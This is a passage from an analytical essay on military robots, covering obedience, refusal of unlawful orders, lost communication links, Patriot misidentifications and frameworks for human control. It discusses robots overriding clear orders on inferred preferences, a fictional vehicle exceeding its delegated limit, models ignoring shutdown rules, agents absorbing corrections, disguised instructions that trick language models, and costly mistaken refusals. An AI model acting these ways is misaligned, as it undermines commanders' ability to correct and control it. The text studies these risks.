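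When a robot gives its reason for refusing, a person can correct its mistake. But the Nao accepted the promise to catch it without checking that anyone could. If the supply robot worked the same way, the sergeant could make it push the cart by saying nobody was underneath. A robot can reasonably take a person's word for something he can see and it cannot. But his word should not override a hard constraint, and here the robot can look under the cart with its own camera.

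The safety rule is also too broad for a battlefield. Almost any movement on a shelled road could harm someone, and Briggs and Scheutz count the robot as one of the agents that could be harmed. Taken literally, their rule would let the supply robot refuse every dangerous delivery. Designers would have to set a threshold for risk to people and ignore risk to the robot. Briggs and Scheutz present their system as a proof of concept, and they hand-wrote its explanations for refusing.

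### Following the words or the intention

When the robot moves aside because that is the less serious mistake, it is serving what the sergeant wants as best it can, since his words alone do not make that clear. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how far a robot should go in acting on what a person wants rather than on the order alone. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step, and a robot can follow it or do something else. The robot's goal is to bring about the outcome the person wants, but only the person knows what that is.

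Each action has features, such as speed, noise and risk, and the person's preferences give each feature a weight. An action's value is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The person is "noisily rational", which means that they usually order the best action but sometimes make a mistake:

chance of ordering an action ∝ exp(value of the action ÷ β)

An operator with a small β almost always orders the best action, but the orders become random as β grows very large. Suppose β is 2, the road is worth 4 to the operator, and the track is worth 2. The probability that the operator orders the road is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and the probability that they order the track by mistake is about 27%.

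A blindly obedient robot repeats all of these mistakes. A robot can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the operator's preferences from their behaviour. After enough orders, it can work out the weights and take the road even when the operator orders the track. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can outperform the obedient robot only by disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only if the order is the best one. The worse the orders, the larger its eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to learn.

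This result assumes that the robot's model of human preferences contains every feature the person cares about. Suppose the supply robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and speed is the only feature in its model. The model then predicts that a person who values speed will want the robot to drive fast and that anyone who dislikes speed will want it to drive slowly. No weight on speed makes medium the single best choice, so the robot ignores every order to drive at medium speed. Yet the operator may have a good reason for the order, such as getting past the guns quickly without raising a dust cloud that reveals the robot's position to the enemy.

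Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked some features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. So it is safer to give the robot too many features than too few.

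How the robot infers preferences also matters. A robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders were most likely will follow a first order if any other robot of this type would. Its behavior also stays the same if its designers misjudge β, whereas the theoretically best robot's behavior changes.

A robot can also test its model of human preferences. In the simulations, the robot always obeyed its first ten orders. For each one, it inferred preferences from that order alone and checked whether they would have led it to the same action. With a complete model, they nearly always do. If they often don't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

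The evidence comes from simulated people with random preferences, in rounds that didn't affect one another. Real commanders also base their orders on a plan that the robot mostly doesn't know, so its model will always lack features, often important ones. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until then. This is good advice for a military robot. It should use what it infers about the sergeant's intentions to interpret an unclear order or to ask him a question, but not to overrule a clear order.

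However, their argument offers little help with unlawful orders, because it assumes that the person and the robot have the same goal and that the person gives a bad order only by mistake.

### Language models as interpreters

Designers could avoid much ambiguity by giving soldiers a fixed set of commands, but a soldier under fire may not remember them. A language model can interpret ordinary speech, including phrasings that no programmer anticipated, but it also brings new risks. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a paper in *Science Robotics* in which researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue that the safety training of chatbots does not carry over to robots.

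A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but a command to a robot may be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Moving the cart is also harmless unless its owner is underneath it. People have also disguised instructions to trick language models into directing robots to do dangerous things.

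The researchers recommend three defences: explicit written rules in the model's system prompt, safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training data about which actions are safe. The checks deserve the most weight in a military robot because models sometimes disregarded system prompt rules in the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, and training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't rule it out.

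The model on the supply robot should therefore only translate orders. It turns "clear the road" into a command from a short list, such as "move obstacle" or "leave road", and the robot repeats that command to the sergeant. Separate software then checks his key, his authority and the constraints. The model may still mistranslate an order, but it cannot give anyone authority they lack. The robot should also treat only authenticated messages as orders. It can use the words on a sign or in an overheard shout as information about its surroundings, but not as a command.

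### The dispute over refusal

An order can pass every check described so far and still be unlawful. Arkin's governor would block an attack that broke one of its written rules, even if a commander had ordered it. People disagree about whether robots should refuse unlawful orders more generally.

Supporters of letting robots refuse commands start from the duties of soldiers. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Asked about soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs pointed to Arkin's work as an early attempt to give machines something similar. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues consider it critical that robots can reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly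 in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should serve their superiors loyally, but only within the law.

Refusal may matter most in a coup. Someone who wants to seize power by force needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of robots that obeyed whoever controlled it would make a coup easier, because the leader would have fewer people to persuade.

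Opponents reply that commanders cannot take responsibility for a force that may refuse their orders, or plan an operation that depends on it. If the robot never fires near a marked ambulance, an enemy can protect its own positions by parking one beside them. The robot may also misjudge the law. Because most orders are lawful, even a low error rate could lead it to refuse many lawful orders.

Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a robot refuses 95% of the unlawful orders but also mistakenly refuses 2% of the lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses 95 and mistakenly refuses 1,998. About 95% of its refusals are therefore wrong, and commanders would soon have the refusal function removed.

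Now suppose the robot refuses only a few clear cases, such as an order to fire at a marked hospital. It recognises half of the unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses only one lawful order in 50,000. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 of them unlawful, it correctly refuses 50 and mistakenly refuses about two. A commander could accept that error rate, although the robot would still obey the other 50 unlawful orders.

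The numbers support a short list of grounds for refusal that the robot can reliably check. The list should cover only the use of force, so that a mistaken legal judgment does not stop the robot from carrying blood to a hospital. It should never let the robot refuse an order to halt or cease fire, because a robot that could refuse to stop on legal grounds would not be corrigible, and a mistaken legal judgment could keep it shooting.

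A list of this kind offers weak protection against a coup. Two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and a robot cannot settle that dispute. The person who controls its software can also delete the list. Dividing the keys so that no single person can command more than a few units would help more. The army could also require approval from someone outside the chain of command before anyone changes the list or deploys armed robots at home. These rules would slow some legitimate operations, which seems acceptable for deployments at home but much less so for a unit under attack abroad.

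### Between obeying and refusing

Robots can do several things short of refusing an order. Suppose a sergeant's order would endanger a villager under a cart. If the robot's camera detects the villager, the robot can *query* the order by telling the sergeant, who probably didn't know and will withdraw it. If the villager is already crawling out, the robot can *delay* until he is clear. The delay needs a time limit and a report to the sergeant, because delaying indefinitely amounts to refusing the order without authorisation.

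The robot can also *escalate* an unusual order by passing it to the operator or the commander for approval. Escalation takes time, and it achieves nothing if the commander gave the order. Finally, the robot can carry out the order and *log* who gave it, what the sensors detected and which warnings the robot issued. A log doesn't prevent harm, but it makes responsibility harder to deny later, as long as the person who gave the order cannot erase it. Logging alone is enough for an order that might waste fuel or scrape a wall, but not for one that might kill someone.

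Queries and escalations also use up people's attention. If an operator runs twenty vehicles and each asks five questions an hour, a question arrives every 36 seconds. The operator will soon approve them all without reading them. Designers should therefore set a threshold, as in the calculation for the cart, so that the robot asks only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption.

### Who may limit a military system

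Someone has to decide which commands a military robot will refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, went to court in a dispute that began over whether a supplier may set such limits.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of a court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth directed that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts over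 dangers such as spying or sabotage.

The Pentagon denied wanting the prohibited uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, radio station WFMD reports. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure what the system will do in an operation.

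Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The company also argues that the government punished it for its views. It warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Varona reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials have supported the company in court, Foretek reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

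Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a proper hearing and exceeded the Secretary's powers under the law in question, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. She also found that Anthropic has no access to its models once the government deploys them. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

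On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. It held that this law, unlike the one at issue in California, does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law does require one.

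The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. A supplier without access to a delivered model cannot switch it off, but any refusals the supplier trained into the model remain. The appeals court relied on this second point, finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

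Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court appears not to have decided as of early December. For now, contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other government agencies can still work with Anthropic (MeriTalk).

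National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 applies the Pentagon's position in the dispute to every supplier. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system used for national security. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

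The Pentagon is right that a commander needs to know in advance what a robot will refuse. If the supplier could change what it refuses during a war, the robot might fail soldiers who were counting on it. But allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, which is vague about autonomous weapons, and to directives that the Pentagon can rewrite. Until legislators set clearer limits, a supplier's terms are one of the few checks from outside the government.

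The best compromise for the supply robot is to settle the list of refusals before the army buys the robot. The supplier and the department write each refusal into the specification, testers check it, and afterwards only the department can approve a change. A supplier that cannot accept the permitted uses should decline the contract. The memorandum seems to allow this arrangement, since the supplier would have no power over the robot after delivery. Officials might still object to a particular refusal.

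These terms also prevent the supplier's engineers from switching off a dangerous robot gun, even if they discover that it mistakes medical drones for attackers. The contract should therefore name an officer who receives such warnings at any hour and has a key that can disable every gun of that type.

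## Keeping control when the link fails or time is short

An officer with a key can disable a dangerous gun only if the gun receives the order. Hills, equipment faults and enemy jamming can cut a robot off from the people in charge of it. Even when the link works, people may have only seconds to decide, or too many robots may need decisions at once. The designers and the commander must therefore decide beforehand what a robot will do if it gets no answer in time.

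### Four responses to a lost link

Unmanned aircraft lose contact with their operators routinely, and seldom with serious consequences, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). They normally circle until the link returns. A robot can also return to base, continue its task, or end the mission in a safe state. The best response depends on the task:

| Task | Hold | Return | Continue | End the mission safely |
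|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying water on a shelled road | Good under cover, dangerous in the open | Good if the robot has just driven that road | Only if the commander has approved the whole route | Park off the road with the brakes on |
| Watching an area from the air | Good for a few minutes, if there is fuel | Usually best | Only in airspace closed to other aircraft | Land, or as a last resort crash on empty ground |
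| Carrying wounded soldiers | Uses up time they may not have | Takes them back towards the fighting | Usually best | Only where medics can reach them |
| Shooting down attacking drones | Stop firing and stay put | Stop firing, then move | Unsafe, because nobody can stop the gun | Stop firing and lock the gun |

Following the last row means the army will lose some supply robots, because an enemy can jam the link to stop their guns from firing and then send in drones. But a gun that kept firing without the link could hit a friendly aircraft, and its operator could not stop it.

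The right response can also change within seconds. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, describes an accident in which the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost the signal from the aircraft during take-off. The pilot had just been correcting the drone's tendency to turn left. The drone was moving faster than 50 knots and no longer detected a signal from the ground, so its software continued the take-off, as designed. It ran off the left side of the runway, hit a sign and caught fire. Continuing is a sensible default for an aircraft that is rolling straight, but this one was veering left.

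Ending the mission can be just as costly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Failure Doomed Predator* reports that a Predator near Balad in Iraq lost all communications after an electrical fault, shut down its own engine, went into a spin and crashed. This default keeps an uncontrolled aircraft from straying into somebody else's airspace, but it guarantees the loss of the aircraft ($4.5 million in this case) and is safe only over empty ground.

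Designers also have to decide how long the robot should go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. If the supply robot drives at 6 m/s, it covers 30 metres without supervision in a five-second wait and 360 metres in a one-minute wait. But with a five-second limit, it will turn back every time a hill blocks the signal for longer than that.

Losing the link should never give the robot more freedom than it had before. Otherwise a goal-driven robot would have another reason to get out of contact. The Pentagon's 2012 directive followed the same principle when it barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing the link.

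### How standing orders go stale

A robot that loses its link acts on the last orders it received, which were based on the situation at the time. Suppose the operator tells the supply robot to return by the same road if it loses contact. If there is a 2% chance each minute that shelling or a wreck makes the road impassable, the chance that the robot can still follow the order after t minutes is 0.98ᵗ, which is 55% after half an hour and 30% after an hour.

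Designers can give each standing order an expiry time. If the commander wants at least an even chance that the road is open, the order to return should expire after 34 minutes, and the robot should then park under cover. Some information stays accurate for longer, such as the location of a river. A platoon's position may be out of date within minutes, and a robot that continues to the old position could deliver the water to the enemy.

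Updating the orders during a mission helps only if the update arrives. A US Department of Defense accident summary describes a crew that took control of an MQ-9 shortly before landing. The pilot changed the starting point of the aircraft's stored emergency mission and tried to send the new version. On the final approach, another MQ-9 on the ground, transmitting at high power, drowned out the signal from the aircraft, which then hit the ground and was a total loss. The robot should confirm which version of its orders it holds, and the operator's screen should show that version rather than the one the operator meant to send.

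### The Fire Scout's wrong turn

On August 2, 2010, the lost-link routine failed on a US Navy helicopter drone, the MQ-8B Fire Scout. Its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River base in Maryland. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said the aircraft should have returned to the airfield immediately and landed. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around the capital, though it was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

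FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the Fire Scout not to follow its programmed procedure. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The aircraft abandoned the routine and carried on, although the link was not really back.

Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first. Each part of the software may work perfectly when testers run it alone. One remedy is to let the robot leave its lost-link routine only after it has exchanged several messages with the operator. A single stray command would then have no effect, unless it was an order to stop, which the robot should always obey.

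Two other precautions worked. The Fire Scout's transponder signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost communications, and the operators regained control by switching to a second ground station. The Navy restricted further flights and corrected the software. A Reaper over Afghanistan also failed to follow its safety procedure, and when its operators could not regain control, an American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

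### Jamming in Ukraine

The Fire Scout lost its link by accident, but in Ukraine both sides try to break each other's links on purpose. Jamming is particularly damaging in the last part of an attack, when the drone is far from its operator, low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal, and close to any jammers protecting the target.

Engineers have responded by automating that part of the flight first. The drones used in Operation Spiderweb could fly it autonomously toward targets that operators had chosen, while the Russian V2U reportedly selects its own targets.

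For a commander, a drone that only completes an attack alone differs from one that also searches for targets alone in how old the last human decision is when it strikes. If a drone flies the last 500 metres alone at 25 m/s, the decision is 20 seconds old. A civilian car can still drive up in that time, and nobody can call off the attack, but the operator saw the place just before. A drone that searches for targets on its own may strike an hour after anyone last saw the area.

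*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a robot which needs a continuous, high-capacity link is vulnerable to interference, and that commanders should delegate more decisions to it. The case for delegation is convincing for steering but much less so for choosing targets. Armies that face radio jamming also have an alternative to autonomy, because a drone can trail a cable to its operator that jamming does not affect.

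### The Patriot shootdowns

People can also lose control of a weapon that is right beside them. In the early hours of March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

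The Patriot is an air defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters and so would have been heading for the battery itself. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the British board of inquiry had found the immediate cause to be that the battery followed its rules for self-defence, misidentified the aircraft and fired on it.

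The board found that several factors contributed. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide, so a returning aircraft could fit them. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment (IFF), which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, also failed. According to FlightGlobal (2004), investigators suspected a loss of power, although the equipment seemed to the crew to be working normally. The report also listed the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

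The battery was in "autonomous mode", which in air defence means fighting on its own, for a reason connected with its communications suite. A person still made the decision to shoot. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to make it, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Register (2004) reports that the inquiry described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology to make decisions but lacked crucial equipment.

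*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises a separate investigation by US Central Command, which attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British findings are more useful to a designer, because narrower criteria would protect an aircraft even when its IFF equipment had failed, whereas repairing the equipment would help only until the next failure.

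A Patriot also misclassified a US Navy aircraft and killed its pilot after a person approved the shot, according to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). In both this case and the Tornado shootdown, the person who approved the shot failed to catch the machine's mistake.

### How far to trust a classification

A crew with 60 seconds can hardly investigate a radar track from scratch, so it has to know how often the computer is right. Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose that 500 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every anti-radiation missile that an enemy fires at it. The missile criteria wrongly fit one friendly flight in 50, and IFF fails on one flight in 20. If these errors are independent, the number of friendly aircraft that look like missiles and do not answer is:

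500 × (1 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 20) = 0.5 for every real missile

One in three objects labelled "missile" on the screen is then a friendly aircraft, even though the computer and IFF both work well most of the time. If the enemy fires ten times as many missiles, the proportion falls to about one in 21. The crew would see the same label in both situations. Showing the evidence instead would help, for example that the object fits the missile criteria, has not answered IFF, and is flying along a route friendly aircraft use to return to base.

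Hepworth and colleagues warn of both automation bias, which they call over-trust, and under-trust, which leads operators to neglect what a machine can do and often to work harder as a result. Training people to be more suspicious can replace over-trust with under-trust. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, Theunissen and Suarez describe an American programme from the 1980s called the Pilot's Associate, which gave fighter pilots computer-generated advice. In critical situations, pilots mistrusted advice that differed from what they expected. A system mistrusted in this way is of little use, because advice matters most when it differs from what the pilot already thinks.

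Operators who have practised only with a simulator in which the machine is always right have no reason to doubt the machine's labels. They are more likely to learn when to trust it if their exercises include its real mistakes at a realistic rate, and if they find out afterwards which calls were wrong.

Arkin's case for expendable robots also applies here. With an unmanned battery, the army could have accepted the loss of a radar in return for a few more seconds to identify the aircraft.

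### How many robots one person can supervise

The Patriot crew had one urgent decision to make, but an operator with many robots may face several at once. Suppose each robot needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes eight seconds. One robot then takes up 8 ÷ 120, or about 6.7%, of the operator's time, and 15 robots take up all of it. Nobody can work without a break for long. If the army plans for operators to be busy 70% of the time, one operator can supervise 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 robots, or ten in practice.

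This calculation uses averages, but requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If they come at random moments, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a request waits before the operator looks at it:

average wait = load × decision time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

| Robots | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 8 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 16 seconds |
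| 14 | 93% | 56 seconds |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 robots to 14 adds 40% to the operator's work and makes the average wait seven times as long. A commander who sees the operator cope well with 10 may wrongly conclude that a few more will do no harm.

Even this table is too optimistic for a battle, because one event often triggers all the requests at once. If enemy drones attack a column of ten robots, all ten may ask at the same moment. One operator needs 80 seconds to answer them all. If each answer is useful only within 20 seconds, only two robots get one in time. Answering all ten in time would take five operators, although one is enough on an average day.

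An operator could also spend two seconds on each of the ten decisions and finish within the 20 seconds, but that may be only enough time to press "approve" without judging the request. Grouping the requests under one answer works better if they concern the same thing, such as one formation of drones, but a mistaken answer then affects all ten robots.

Whether the eight robots without an answer fire depends on whether the operator must approve each shot or veto it. Theunissen and Suarez reproduce Sheridan and Verplank's scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from full human control to a computer that ignores people. At level six, the computer gives a person limited time to veto an action. At level seven, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. If the operator is too busy to use the veto, a level-six weapon in effect operates at level seven, although nobody has changed its settings.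 A weapon that needs approval for each shot does not fire when the operator is overloaded, which protects friendly aircraft but may leave the column undefended.

### Meaningful human control or human command

Diplomats and lawyers have spent years discussing "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real influence over a weapon, beyond nominal approval. There is no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from two earlier reviews:

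- The operator has the training, experience and information to make informed decisions.
- The operator can intervene effectively, and has enough time to do so.
- The system behaves predictably and reliably, and testers have confirmed this.
- Someone is accountable for the system throughout its life, from design to disposal.

By the criteria in this list, the Patriot crew did not have meaningful control over its decision to fire. The crew could have held fire, but it lacked experience and information, and the classification was unreliable.

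Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. They argue that direct oversight conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions, and depends on links an enemy can attack. Their model is mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them work out how. Many Western armies already claim to lead their soldiers this way. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves.

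A fictional story in the 2026 paper shows how command would work. An unmanned vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has chosen a partly covered route and told the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

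The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded its delegated limit when nobody could object, and its designers meant it to give itself more freedom in such cases. This is harmless when it involves a stretcher and two percentage points of delay, but a gun that exceeded its thirty-minute limit in the same way would be extremely dangerous. The commander could have prevented the problem by adding a sentence to the order, such as "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%". The vehicle would then have saved the soldier without exceeding its limits.

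Mission command also depends on qualities that machines lack. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, and propose that the commander's confidence in its performance can be enough. But a lieutenant understands the purpose of an order, knows many things the order leaves out, and can face a court martial for ignoring it. The paper places accountability partly with the military unit as a team, which matches how armies work but could make it easier for team members to blame one another.

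The two ideas differ less than their names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues say that control need not mean steering by remote control, and their model keeps the commander's limits and reports. The UN experts in Geneva now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which covers both ideas. Command describes well how to use an unarmed robot that will be out of contact. With armed robots, it would be a mistake to give up the second element of control, the ability to intervene, wherever the link and the time allow it.

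### The Controllability Trap

Neither idea explains how a commander would notice that they are losing control. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring the commander's control during the mission. The paper is about AI agents, which interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools, and it lists six ways people can lose control of them.

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
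|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Average match between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's | Largest gap between their levels of confidence on key questions |
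| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of an "irreversibility budget" still unspent |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Agents in a group react to each other's odd behaviour until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond correctly and keep to their orders |

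Correction absorption is the least obvious of these. A drone told to move its camera away from a false target may confirm the order but then point the camera away for only 40% of the time, a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones, such as calling off a mission. During operations, small test commands that look like routine orders would show whether the agent still responds properly.

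The framework converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the *control quality score*. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator checks more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agent may take only actions it can reverse, and from 0.2 to 0.4 it may only hold its position and protect itself unless a person authorises something else. Below 0.2, the agent enters a safe state. Separate software enforces these restrictions, so the agent's own reasoning cannot override them.

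When the link fails, this gives the opposite result to the fictional evacuation. Suppose the scale for state divergence falls steadily from 1 to 0 over an hour without contact. The score then drops below 0.8 after 12 minutes and below 0.2 after 48, when the robot must go into its safe state. Even before then, the robot must limit itself to reversible actions if it misses a scheduled update. A robot gains nothing by losing its link under these rules, but an enemy has more reason to jam it. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and proposes remedies that include varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret.

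Nobody appears to have tested any of this on a real or simulated system. The paper's evidence is an invented scenario in which eight drones watch a river crossing. False sensor data misleads three of them, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and the commander resets one drone's beliefs. Twelve minutes later, the score is back at 0.86. This contradicts the paper's own formula, because the score is the lowest of six numbers and one of them, the irreversibility measure, had already fallen to 0.71. That measure cannot rise unless the commander enlarges the budget, which the scenario does not mention.

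The framework could also overload the operator, as Sahoo acknowledges. In the scenario, each drone reports its state every 15 minutes. If the operator takes a minute to read and confirm each report, eight drones use 53% of the operator's time. If each drone also needs an eight-second decision every two minutes, that uses another 53%, more than one person can handle in total. Some of the measures also need information that is hard to get in battle, such as how confident the operator is about each key question.

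The individual parts are more promising than the overall score. Designers could start with the correction ratio and the irreversibility budget, which apply to any robot whose behaviour they can measure. They could then run trials to see whether a low value predicts trouble.

### Limits in advance or supervision during the mission

A commander can keep control by setting limits on time, area and target type before the mission, or by having somebody supervise it live. Mark Roorda, in another chapter of the NATO volume, argues that the decisive moment comes before launch. The law does not require the weapon to tell soldiers from civilians, he writes, as long as the effects of people's attack decisions are lawful. NATO's targeting procedure has six phases, in which people analyse the commander's goals, choose and check targets, compare the available weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the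 attack, and assess the result. Nobody can influence the direct effects after the "point of no return", which is the launch for a weapon that finds its own targets, so people must have satisfied themselves about those effects by then.

Roorda's argument shows why a fairly simple weapon can be lawful in an empty stretch of sea and unlawful in a town. He also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may understand less about how a more sophisticated weapon will react, and may want to restrict it more tightly. But planners cannot foresee everything. For example, a medical aircraft may appear after the launch.

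To illustrate the choice, suppose that a friendly aircraft enters the permitted area of the supply robot's gun once every ten hours on average, that the gun would fire at every one, and that an attentive operator stops four out of five of these shots.

| | Gun on for 30 minutes | Gun on for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody supervises | 5% chance of firing at a friend | 55% |
| Operator supervises | 1% | 15% |

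With these numbers, adding a short time limit reduces risk more than adding an operator. The limit also keeps working when the enemy jams the link or the operator is busy with nine other robots. Supervision is still worthwhile because it removes most of the remaining risk and is the only protection against events nobody planned for.

Limits on time, area and target type differ in reliability. A time limit depends on a clock, which is hard for an enemy to interfere with. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam, so the gun should switch off when it cannot reliably determine its position. A limit on target type depends on the classifier, which can make mistakes. The Patriot battery was supposed to shoot at missiles, but it shot down an aircraft. The commander should therefore rely on time and area first, and treat the restriction to drones as an extra safeguard.

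A time limit does not reduce the risk if the operator merely restarts the clock each time it runs out. Sixteen consecutive thirty-minute authorisations then carry the same 55% risk as a single eight-hour one. Before each renewal, the operator should check which friendly aircraft are due in the next half hour, and the gun should stay off if the operator cannot find out.

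## Testing whether the robot meets its requirements

A thirty-minute limit protects friendly aircraft only if the gun switches off after thirty minutes. Testers need to check this, along with the supply robot's other requirements, before an official approves the robot for use. The robot is harder to test than an ordinary truck because it has nobody on board to compensate for a fault, as a truck driver does by slowing down when the brakes feel weak. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that responsibility for safety therefore shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test the machine. The department adds that testers often receive requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

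### The order of work

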